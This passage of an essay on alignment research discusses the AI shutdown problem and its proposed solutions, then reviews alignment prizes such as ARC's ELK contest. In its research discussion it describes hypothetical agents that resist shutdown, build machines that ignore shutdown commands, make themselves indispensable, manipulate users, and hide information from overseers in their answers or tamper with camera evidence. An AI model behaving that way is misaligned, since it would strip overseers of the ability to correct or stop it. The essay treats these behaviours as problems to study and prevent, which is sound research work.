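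These results do build on one another, but Thornley worked on every one after the first. Most of the other researchers went back to the 2015 paper and started again. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists seven rival approaches, including making the agent believe that shutdown is impossible and giving it goals that expire. It reports that only two have been tested in experiments, and describes many of the rest as hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's systems. Still, researchers on shutdown share a list of requirements, which puts them in a better position than Kuhn's early students of light, who each rebuilt the subject from its foundations.

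### Refuting a proposal and repairing it

The problem's greatest strength is that proposed solutions can be refuted. Soares and colleagues showed that utility indifference could lead an agent to build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button when a coin lands tails, or to build construction machines that ignore shutdown commands.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a change that *Human Control* calls causal indifference. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

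E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where U_N is its utility for normal work and U_S its utility for shutting down. The "do" means that one imagines somebody fixing the button's state from outside. Finding the button unpressed may tell you how the coin landed, but fixing it there tells you nothing.

Suppose heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails 0. With the button fixed at unpressed, the coin is still fair, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to build it. On the building site, machines that ignore the command are worth 10 in normal work and −1,000 after a press, which totals −990. Machines that obey are worth 9 in normal work and, say, 1 after a press, which totals 10, so the agent now builds these instead.

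Soares's sorting question also applies to this method. The formula adds the outcome with a press to the outcome without one and ignores how likely each is, so it drops the same two preferences as Thornley's Neutrality+ in the four-action example used above to illustrate Snyder's proof.

Carey and Everitt then found a fault in the repaired version. An agent that doesn't care whether people press the button has no reason to tell them things that would make them want to press it. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample for each earlier algorithm they examine, including one in which the agent learns what a human wants and tries to provide it. Such an agent may ignore instructions if the human isn't very rational or if the agent started with the wrong assumptions about human values.

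### The claim that the problem is solved

Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, commented under the contest announcement that the technical side of corrigibility was "mostly solved by now, even for AGI" (AI with general abilities like a person's). In Holtman's view, the big open problem is the policy problem of forcing people who deploy AI to use the known methods even when this costs them money. Holtman listed papers that define corrigibility mathematically and construct agents that have it, and complained that people on forums preferred to argue about proposals backed only by "speculation and gut feelings".

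Holtman thinks the 2015 attempt failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual, a mistake that Taylor's "do" corrects. When another commenter asked about MIRI's impossibility results, Holtman answered that MIRI had none, only a proof that one approach didn't work. That seems right, and Snyder's later proof doesn't rule out every solution either, only those that meet both of its conditions.

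One reader of a Holtman paper called it a solution in a toy problem, but said it would be "a big deal" if it succeeded where MIRI had failed. This reader thought the hard part of alignment is how training determines what a model turns out like, which a well-chosen utility function doesn't settle. A second commenter, Simon, objected that some methods on the list avoid the difficulty by building something that isn't an agent. Simon thought an AI would have to search for ways to reach a goal to do anything people can't yet do, and wanted a method that made this search safe. Holtman replied to the first commenter that until somebody builds an AGI, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make one corrigible.

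Thornley later made the more technical objection that Holtman's agents, like Armstrong's, behave as if certain that nobody will shut them down. Such an agent would still build the machines that ignore shutdown commands, and would make long-term investments even if it was very likely to be shut down before they paid off.

Newer papers differ on how much of the problem remains unsolved. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that it says meets four of the five requirements from 2015, with an extension for the remaining one, which concerns newly created agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls stable indifference to correction an unsolved design problem, but it cites only the 2015 paper for this, which is too old to show whether the problem has been solved since.

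These people are partly talking about different problems: meeting a list of requirements inside a mathematical model, getting the same behaviour from a trained system, and keeping it in a system much more capable than people. Holtman's claim is plausible for some versions of the first. A proof or a counterexample could settle whether a particular design meets a particular list, and Thornley's objection is of that kind. Most of the argument under the announcement was about which problem matters.

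Even the short list includes a loosely defined requirement, Thornley's condition that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a neutral agent that passes up a longer life half the time can still receive the maximum usefulness score, however many coins it misses by doing so. Thorstad calls such losses a high "safety tax". Two people could accept every theorem about this agent and still disagree about whether it solves the shutdown problem, so the problem is not well-posed until someone defines competence.

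### A different target

Carey and Everitt think researchers should aim for a different property, which they call shutdown instructability. Let U be the human's utility, and U₀ what it would be if the agent shut down. The property has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent and any sub-agents shut down whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: the human asks whenever, given what they know, E[U] < E[U₀].
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0, so shutting down isn't itself expected to do harm.

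In a comment on Akash's (2023) repost of the contest results, Carey gave juggling dynamite as an example of what the caution requirement forbids. Without that requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The proof that such an agent benefits the human is short. If the human expects carrying on to be worse than stopping, they ask the agent to stop, and it does. If they don't, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. In both cases E[U] is at least E[U₀], and caution keeps E[U₀] from being negative.

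Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't manipulate people. Carey called this "not quite what we need for a safety guarantee", because an agent can leave people ignorant without manipulating them. The new property also has a gap, since it would allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

Carey and Everitt also proved that an obedient agent that keeps its user vigilant leaves the user at least as well off as a shutdown would, whatever the user comes to want, provided the change doesn't make the user less vigilant. They contrast this with a disobedient chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user then says. The chatbot can still shut down every time it should, but it would fail a user who came to care only about being obeyed.

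The new requirements are harder to meet. Two of the three, vigilance and caution, are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a task reward subject to all three, so applying it directly would require that function as an input. As they point out, anyone who had the function could build an agent to maximise it, and corrigibility was supposed to protect people if they got the function wrong. Researchers have also said little about what "shutdown" means for an advanced system. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and if the system has handed its work to other agents, cutting its power may not stop that work.

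So the question has changed, and whether that is progress depends on why. When MIRI regrouped its problems in 2018, some categories disappeared though no one had solved or refuted anything. Here, people had stated the old target and the methods for reaching it precisely enough for Carey and Everitt to find what was missing. They can say what the change gained, which is a proof that meeting the new target benefits the human, and what it gave up. I count that as progress. It supports the claim that stating the shutdown problem moved the field forward, but not the claim that the field now knows which problem to solve. It also partly supports the view that the field's best contributions are new questions, although Carey and Everitt reached theirs by working on an old one.

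### From the theorems to the worry

The original worry was that people might be unable to stop an AI system before it did something terrible. Thorstad restates the shutdown problem to match that worry. His version requires only that an agent shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and that it not try to prevent such requests. He thinks the existing theorems give little reason to believe these conditions are hard to meet.

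One of his targets is a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they never met in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For example, an agent in a new situation might be able to shut down or move to one of nine states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. The new function fits the training just as well, so the agent is just as likely to have learned it. If nothing else distinguishes the ten options, only about one function in ten favours shutdown.

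Thorstad accepts the proof but not the assumption, which implies that training teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar cases. A person who finds someone else's albino snake unattended isn't more likely to steal it just because there are several other things to do with it. Similarly, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that obedience to shutdown requests will carry over to the cases that matter.

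*The Veto Variable* sets out the rival views on what training produces. Christiano argues that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-correcting, so that small errors shrink. Joseph Carlsmith examined whether training produces systems that scheme to protect their goals, and left the question open. According to *The Veto Variable*, "no result currently adjudicates" between them. A design that meets all five requirements on paper wouldn't settle the dispute either, because it wouldn't show what training produces.

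*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) is unusually explicit about the gap between a theorem and a safe system. It proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down and placing it in an inner sandbox, which it must escape to press the shutdown button. An informal theorem concludes that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, but this depends on several assumptions. Any AI able to do something dangerous must have had a weaker predecessor that could already escape the inner sandbox, so capabilities can't jump too far at once. The AI must really pursue the goal it was given. People must also not push ahead after an AI has shut itself down, which no agent design can guarantee. This last requirement is much like Holtman's policy problem.

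The experiments on neutral agents are the best evidence that the formal work bears on real systems. Thornley turned a theorem's condition into a training target, and the training partly worked on two small language models. Thornley claims only that neutrality is a "third line of defence", behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. One attraction is that people would need to get only this simple property right at the first attempt, since they could then shut the agent down and correct its other faults. That would be a useful answer to the worry, but nobody has tested it on a system capable of serious resistance.

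### Scoring the problem on Kuhn's conditions

The subtitle of Thornley's 2024 paper calls the shutdown problem a puzzle for decision theorists. It only partly meets Kuhn's standards for a puzzle. It has rules that exclude many answers, and researchers use them to reject one another's designs, but the rules on competence and the meaning of "shutdown" are incomplete. Thorstad also drops the rule that an agent mustn't cause its own shutdown, and Kuhn would probably say this defines a new puzzle.

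Carey and Everitt's version of the problem has a trivial solution, an agent that does no work. It always shuts down safely because it obeys every request and nobody ever needs to make one. If the agent must also be useful, nobody can guarantee that a solution exists. Mathematicians work without that guarantee too, so its absence doesn't stop people from making progress on a precise version of the problem.

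### A listed problem without a precise statement

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists thirteen problems and counts the research agendas that address each. Six agendas address the problem about corrigibility, and none address the problem that any plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to check.

A newcomer to this second problem would first have to ask what counts as a plan and how much help people may have in checking it. If someone proposed that people check a summary instead, nobody could say whether that solved the problem or avoided it. There are also no results to build on. Yet the problem bears on the original worry at least as directly as the shutdown problem does, and that is the test the shutdown problem has the most difficulty meeting.

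Problems don't need a precise statement to attract the most work, though. The list has 29 agendas for the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and 26 for the problem that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors, and it states each problem in a sentence or two. People can study small versions of both in existing models, so they can learn from experiments before anyone has agreed on a definition. They can't yet do that for the problem of plans too complex for anyone to check.

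## What prizes in alignment theory have asked for and paid for

Since 2017, sponsors have offered money for work on several alignment problems that nobody had stated precisely and on at least one precisely stated conjecture. Their rules and lists of winners test P3, the premise that problem lists and prizes reward only answers to questions somebody has already stated.

### A prize with no set problem

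In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, offered $5,000 of Paul Christiano's money for new ideas about alignment. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) required entries to be new, public and about aligning AI systems smarter than people, but it set no specific problem. Entries could be of any length, and philosophy and strategy were as welcome as mathematics. A paper arguing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought could also qualify. The organisers said the judging would be subjective, and Christiano had the final word.

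More than 40 entries arrived in two months, and the organisers tripled the money to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won the first prize of $5,000 for "Goodhart Taxonomy". Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, and Garrabrant sorted the ways this happens. The law was already well known and the post proved nothing new. Garrabrant linked to an earlier version, which had one fewer category, no names and fewer examples, so that the judges could see how little was recent. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) thought this new breakdown of the law was very valuable. They also gave $2,000 to John Maxwell for a post whose main proposal they didn't much like, because they found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.

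Later rounds rewarded similar work alongside technical papers. In the second, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Alex Zhu $1,000 for posts with "good framings of several problems". In the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Vanessa Kosoy $7,500, three-quarters of that round's money, for an essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda. They most valued its explanation of why Kosoy was working on those problems, which was concrete enough for people to disagree with. In the fourth, "Embedded Agency" shared first place and won $7,500, and Wei Dai won $2,500 for two posts, including "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety".

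These five awards, for sorting, framing or naming problems, total $23,500, about two-fifths of the $60,000 the prize paid out. Someone else might classify a few entries differently, but by any reasonable count some of the money went to such work.

### Why the entries fell

| Round | Entries | Money paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | under $375 |
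| January–April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 participants | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev stopped after the fourth round. Some of the fall in numbers comes from a change in counting, since the organisers counted participants in the third round and allowed only one entry each in the fourth. That can hardly explain the whole fall, and commenters on their last *Announcement* offered many other explanations.

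Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off. A reader objected that the number of entries should stabilize on its own, because fewer entries give each entrant a better chance. The average payment rose more than fivefold, although entrants couldn't have known that in advance. Slepnev replied that nobody does good safety work for a mere chance at $5,000. On this view, people enter mainly for the prestige, and a prize with few entrants is less prestigious, so a drop in entries leads to further drops.

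Other readers thought that the winners had put newcomers off. One participant guessed that about thirty people had tried early on and then seen that the winning entries were more polished than anything they could hope to write. Another felt it wasn't worth competing with professionals who already had funding. The list of winners gives this some support, since Garrabrant, Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared $38,000 of the $60,000. But Turner was close to the kind of newcomer the organisers wanted. He was researching molecule design when he won $2,500 in the third round for an idea he had developed in his spare time, at five to ten hours a week. He shared first place in the fourth round.

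People also disagreed about whether a prize should go to work that would have happened anyway. The second round's first prize had gone to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and a reader saw no point in rewarding work already under way. Christiano answered that he wanted good alignment work to be funded consistently. He argued that refusing to pay for such work would save him some money but do nothing for that aim, and that every future winner would have to pretend the prize had made a difference. When Slepnev asked how to word a rule against such awards, the reader didn't want one either, because people would game it.

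The prize seems to have made a difference for two of the entries about questions. Garrabrant said that the taxonomy had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20 per cent written, and would probably have stayed unfinished. Kosoy, who was reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, probably wouldn't have written the agenda essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. In the two-task model, a prize for proofs draws a researcher away from reformulating. This prize instead led a mathematician who preferred to publish answers to publish some questions. In both cases, though, the author already had most of the ideas, so the prize got questions written up, but there is less reason to think it prompted new ones.

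Slepnev concluded from the comments that a competition for the best work was the wrong tool, and that beginners needed smaller and steadier rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. One reader replied that money wouldn't produce more mentors, because the field's senior researchers were its scarcest resource. Another thought the organisers had given up too soon. Researchers plan their work months ahead, so a sponsor who wants to influence those plans has to promise to keep paying, which takes money and trust. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers sent several reminders, and one who later looked for the post couldn't find it.

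### Paying for a move in a game

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a year-old organisation that then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, tried a more structured prize. ARC couldn't state its problem precisely, but it had a way to show that an answer was wrong.

ARC explained the problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault's defences, and a predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A thief, or the AI itself, might put a picture in front of the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there after it is gone. The predictor's internal state must in some sense contain information about this tampering, since the predictor forecasts the camera's view correctly. ARC wants to train a "reporter" that reads this internal state and says truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

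People can check the reporter's answers only in cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter would pass that check. An honest reporter translates the information in the predictor into answers. The other kind, which ARC calls a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give different answers only in the cases that matter, where the person is fooled.

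Entrants proposed ways of training the reporter, and ARC looked for a conceivable situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations ARC had already thought of. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled all of them, so that ARC had to come up with a new one, and the most promising could win $50,000. The rules also allowed prizes for new counterexamples and for clarifying some aspect of the problem. The rules were stricter for later entrants, because ARC could publish a common idea with its counterexample, and every later proposal then had to handle that counterexample too.

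Three families of proposals show how the grading worked.

- **Reward varied answers.** A human simulator says the same thing about a real diamond and a convincing picture of one, whereas an honest reporter distinguishes them. But a reporter could get the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describing some random situation that fits the video. ARC's list already covered this, so the best of these proposals got honourable mentions of $1,000.
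- **Make the reporter useful to a second AI.** The reporter could hide information for the other AI in the phrasing of its answers, which again earned only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. That was a new assumption, so these proposals won prizes.
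- **Penalise sudden changes.** Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The honest reporter says much the same about each attempt, but the human simulator abruptly changes its answer when the screen becomes too fast to see. Sam Marks proposed penalising such jumps. ARC's reply was that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter would jump as well.

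ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported that, after receiving 30 proposals, ARC had awarded $70,000 to eight people. The largest award, $20,000, went to Marks. The contest eventually drew 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported a total of $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, though nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying somewhat different standards in the two halves of the contest, but entrants could test a proposal against ARC's list before submitting it. Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had no such list and relied on the organisers' feedback. The worked examples in ARC's report probably helped as much as the rules did. The report went through a series of proposals and counterexamples, and entrants learned from these how to continue the series, much as students in Kuhn's account learn from exemplars.

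Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 in ARC's ELK contest, but he couldn't accept the money because he sat on ARC's board. In *Consider trying the ELK contest*, he explained why the method treats one conceivable failure as enough to reject an idea. Alignment theory has no natural feedback to show whether an insight matters, so people can easily spend years on "fake progress". With this method, they find out much sooner that they need another idea. The drawback is that it rejects an idea that would work in nearly every realistic case just as it rejects a hopeless one.

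### The AI Alignment Awards

The contest on the shutdown problem, in which Thornley and Snyder won prizes, ran alongside one on goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants could propose a solution to either problem. They could also define the shutdown problem better, find a new difficulty with it or suggest a new way of thinking about it.

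The panel drew the sharpest criticism. Its four senior judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. In the comments on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, a machine-learning researcher called Jan counted one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four. Jan thought they could judge the contest well, but expected outsiders to conclude that the alignment community couldn't find one senior researcher who took it seriously, despite having hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety prize, agreed, saying that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" even if the judging was fair.

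The organisers replied that hardly anyone else had thought much about these problems. Langosco was first author on the paper that introduced goal misgeneralisation, and Soares on the 2015 corrigibility paper. Established researchers weren't the main audience anyway. Jan still expected more than 60 per cent of his lab to react badly. Both sides may have been right, since the people best able to judge a young field's problems are likely to belong to one of its schools, and outsiders have little reason to trust a school to judge itself.

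Koen Holtman, who thinks the technical side of corrigibility is mostly solved, asked what would happen to less radical entries, because he associated Soares and Wentworth with the opinion that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment. He also offered to join the panel. The results ease his worry a little. Ethan Perez and colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models, which is ordinary experimental work.

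Holtman also found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays that students would judge in the first round, and said that calling this a research contest might offend actual researchers. The organisers replied that students would screen entries only if there were a lot of them. They had kept the format short so that people wouldn't spend weeks on a bad idea, and they would often invite entrants with promising ideas to write more. Holtman thought this explanation made the contest look "less weird" and suggested adding it to the website. The official rules allowed 1,000 words and gave a different deadline because the organisers had posted an old version by mistake.

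Those old rules gave 25 per cent of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50 per cent for explaining how the entry addressed it or otherwise advanced the science, and 25 per cent for explaining the proposal's limitations. The judges may not have used these weights, but some of their comments fit them. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework for how a system in training picks up a goal related to the intended one, and Snyder received the same sum for a theorem. Wentworth wrote that Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem.

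AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes totalling $61,000, and some honourable mentions of $1,000. The largest prize, Thornley's, was $16,000, far less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy lists its grant for the contest as $75,000. Thornley and Snyder together won $27,000 of the final prize money for entries that established exactly where part of the difficulty lies, so this contest, too, paid for better questions.

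### A large prize for a theorem or a definition

ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, came closest to writing formal rules for rewarding a new concept. In September 2022 it offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda by October 2023. The prize covered eight topics, including how an agent should learn in a world with traps, where one wrong action can do irreversible damage. A winning entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, a "novel unexpected mathematical definition" with an array of natural properties, or both.

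To show what this meant, Kosoy listed four earlier results that would have counted when they were new, two of them definitions. Logical induction would presumably have met the standard if it had been on one of the topics, since its criterion is a single sentence from which Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties people wanted. Deciding whether a result was "unexpected" or "natural" depended a good deal on taste, so ALTER used a vote. Four judges would each give a finalist between 0 and 4 points, and a finalist needed at least 12 of the possible 16 to win. One sceptical judge therefore couldn't block an entry that the other three gave full marks.

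There was exactly one submission, and ALTER judged that it didn't merit the prize.

The wording is probably not to blame. Entrants had more than a year, and Kosoy offered to comment on well-written proposals before people did the work. But the topics required a lot of specialised mathematics, and the announcement promised no guidance or mentorship. One reader said they were excited about the prize but "far from good enough" to enter. ARC's contest, which required some familiarity with machine learning and a willingness to ask naive questions, got 197 proposals in a few weeks. Offering $50,000 did not fix the shortage of mathematicians working on Kosoy's agenda.

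### A small bounty on one conjecture

At the other extreme, Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with a comparable error. Their *$500 Bounty Problem* set terms slightly looser than the conjecture as mathematicians would write it. An error two or three times the original would be acceptable. If it was much larger, the sponsors would decide whether to pay, so they would not automatically owe the prize for a proof with a multiple like 1,771.

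The prize terms stated the problem exactly but didn't specify a method, which also protected entrants from the sponsors' mistakes. An early entrant wanted to build the deterministic latent directly from the observed data. The sponsors replied that this probably wouldn't work and recommended another route. After a second reader questioned their reasoning, they admitted that they had been wrong and that the entrant's approach was probably the right one.

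Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty in August 2025 with their own proof, which was flawed. They wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. The bounty's terms covered only a proof, so Harwood and Gillen could not have claimed it for finding the flaw, although this was one of the most useful contributions anyone made to work on the conjecture.

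The successful proof came a year later. Lorell spent about a month working with frontier language models to get a version that would pass Lean's checker, and in *Redux* (2026) called the result unfit for "even impolite human company". Readers using their own AI systems quickly improved the result. One reduced the multiple to 698, and further work reduced it to 96. Another extended the theorem to any number of observed quantities. A third result showed that no multiple below about 1.948 can work, so the 1.82 suggested by Harwood and Gillen's searches was slightly too low.

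Nobody seems to have learned much about natural latents from this so far. One reader asked why the problem was so "cursed", and wondered whether the field lacked a theory that would make the proof short or whether the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell had no idea. Another reader, who had spent a large number of AI tokens on improving the result, didn't think it was particularly important to the wider agenda. That is far from "foundational", and the bounty could settle only whether the conjecture was true, not how much it mattered.

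ARC has offered a similar bounty, of $5,000, for solving either of two self-contained algorithmic questions that came up in ARC's research.

### What this does to P3

| Prize | What the rules could reward | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | any new idea about alignment | Christiano and the organisers | $60,000 over four rounds |
| ELK contest | a proposal that forces a new counterexample, or a clearer problem | ARC | $274,000 for 197 proposals |
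| AI Alignment Awards | progress on either of two problems, or a better account of it | four researchers | $61,000 in final prizes, 118 entries |
| ALTER's prize | a hard theorem or a new definition, on eight topics | four judges | one entry, no award |
| Natural latents bounty | a proof of one conjecture | the people who posed it | the sponsors proved it themselves |

P3 is true only of the last row in the table. Most of the prize money could be won with something other than an answer to a stated question, and in two of the contests a good part of it was demonstrably awarded for questions.

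Still, the more precisely a sponsor describes the subject, the less room there is for a question the sponsor didn't expect. The AI Alignment Awards could pay for a better account of the shutdown problem, so Carey and Everitt's replacement for the 2015 requirements would have qualified easily. "Embedded Agency" would not have, because it isn't about either of the contest's two problems. ALTER could reward a new concept only if it belonged to the learning-theoretic agenda. Only the AI Alignment Prize was open to any question about alignment, and as a result nobody outside could check its judging.

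Contests also don't always pay for every kind of work their rules allow. ARC was willing to reward people for clarifying its problem, but it said its 32 prizes went to proposals that got past the listed counterexamples. Most entrants presumably aimed at the part of the rules that was easiest to understand.

Sponsors outside alignment theory have paid for questions in similar ways. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI worldviews asked for "novel considerations" that might change its mind about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and received 135 submissions. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft also announced a separate retrospective award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for work it had already published. LessWrong's annual review similarly honours posts that still look good after at least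 a year.

### Results and recruits

Several of these sponsors were more interested in finding researchers than in the entries themselves. Karnofsky wrote that the ELK contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire. Kosoy called hiring the "foremost reason" for ALTER's prize. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards listed finding promising researchers first among their aims and progress on the problems last.

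Whether the ELK prize succeeded therefore depends on whether it was meant to buy new ideas or to find people to hire. ARC found that most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much they would converge. That makes $274,000 poor value as a purchase of new ideas. The prize looks much better as a way to find researchers, because a stranger who reads a difficult report and independently reaches the same ideas as ARC can probably do ARC's kind of work. Paying $1,000 for an idea ARC already had makes much more sense as part of a hiring test.

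Thornley's prize is the clearest case where supporting the researcher mattered more than rewarding the entry. The submission already sketched a training method that rewards an agent for balanced choices. Soares, who judged the entry, called it "a great start" but wanted it to be much shorter and go deeper. A panel looking only for finished results might reasonably have passed it over. Thornley said he intended to keep investigating, and that work led to the later papers and experiments on neutral agents.

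A sponsor can also find people through a target prize, but learns less about them. ALTER's prize had such a high threshold that it paid nothing and found nobody, and an applicant who was nearly good enough had nothing to gain by entering. The $500 bounty did better with much less money. Harwood and Gillen originally planned to try for it and ended up correcting its sponsors. Their work showed more skill than many winning essays, and a sponsor looking for recruits would have noticed them, even though the bounty had nothing to offer them.

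A correct proof of an exact conjecture is becoming weaker evidence about the person who submits it. A year after the flawed proof, readers who hadn't posed the problem were improving the new proof with AI systems, sometimes without following all the details themselves. A sponsor who wants to hire the person submitting a proof would learn more by asking for an explanation of it or for a better conjecture.
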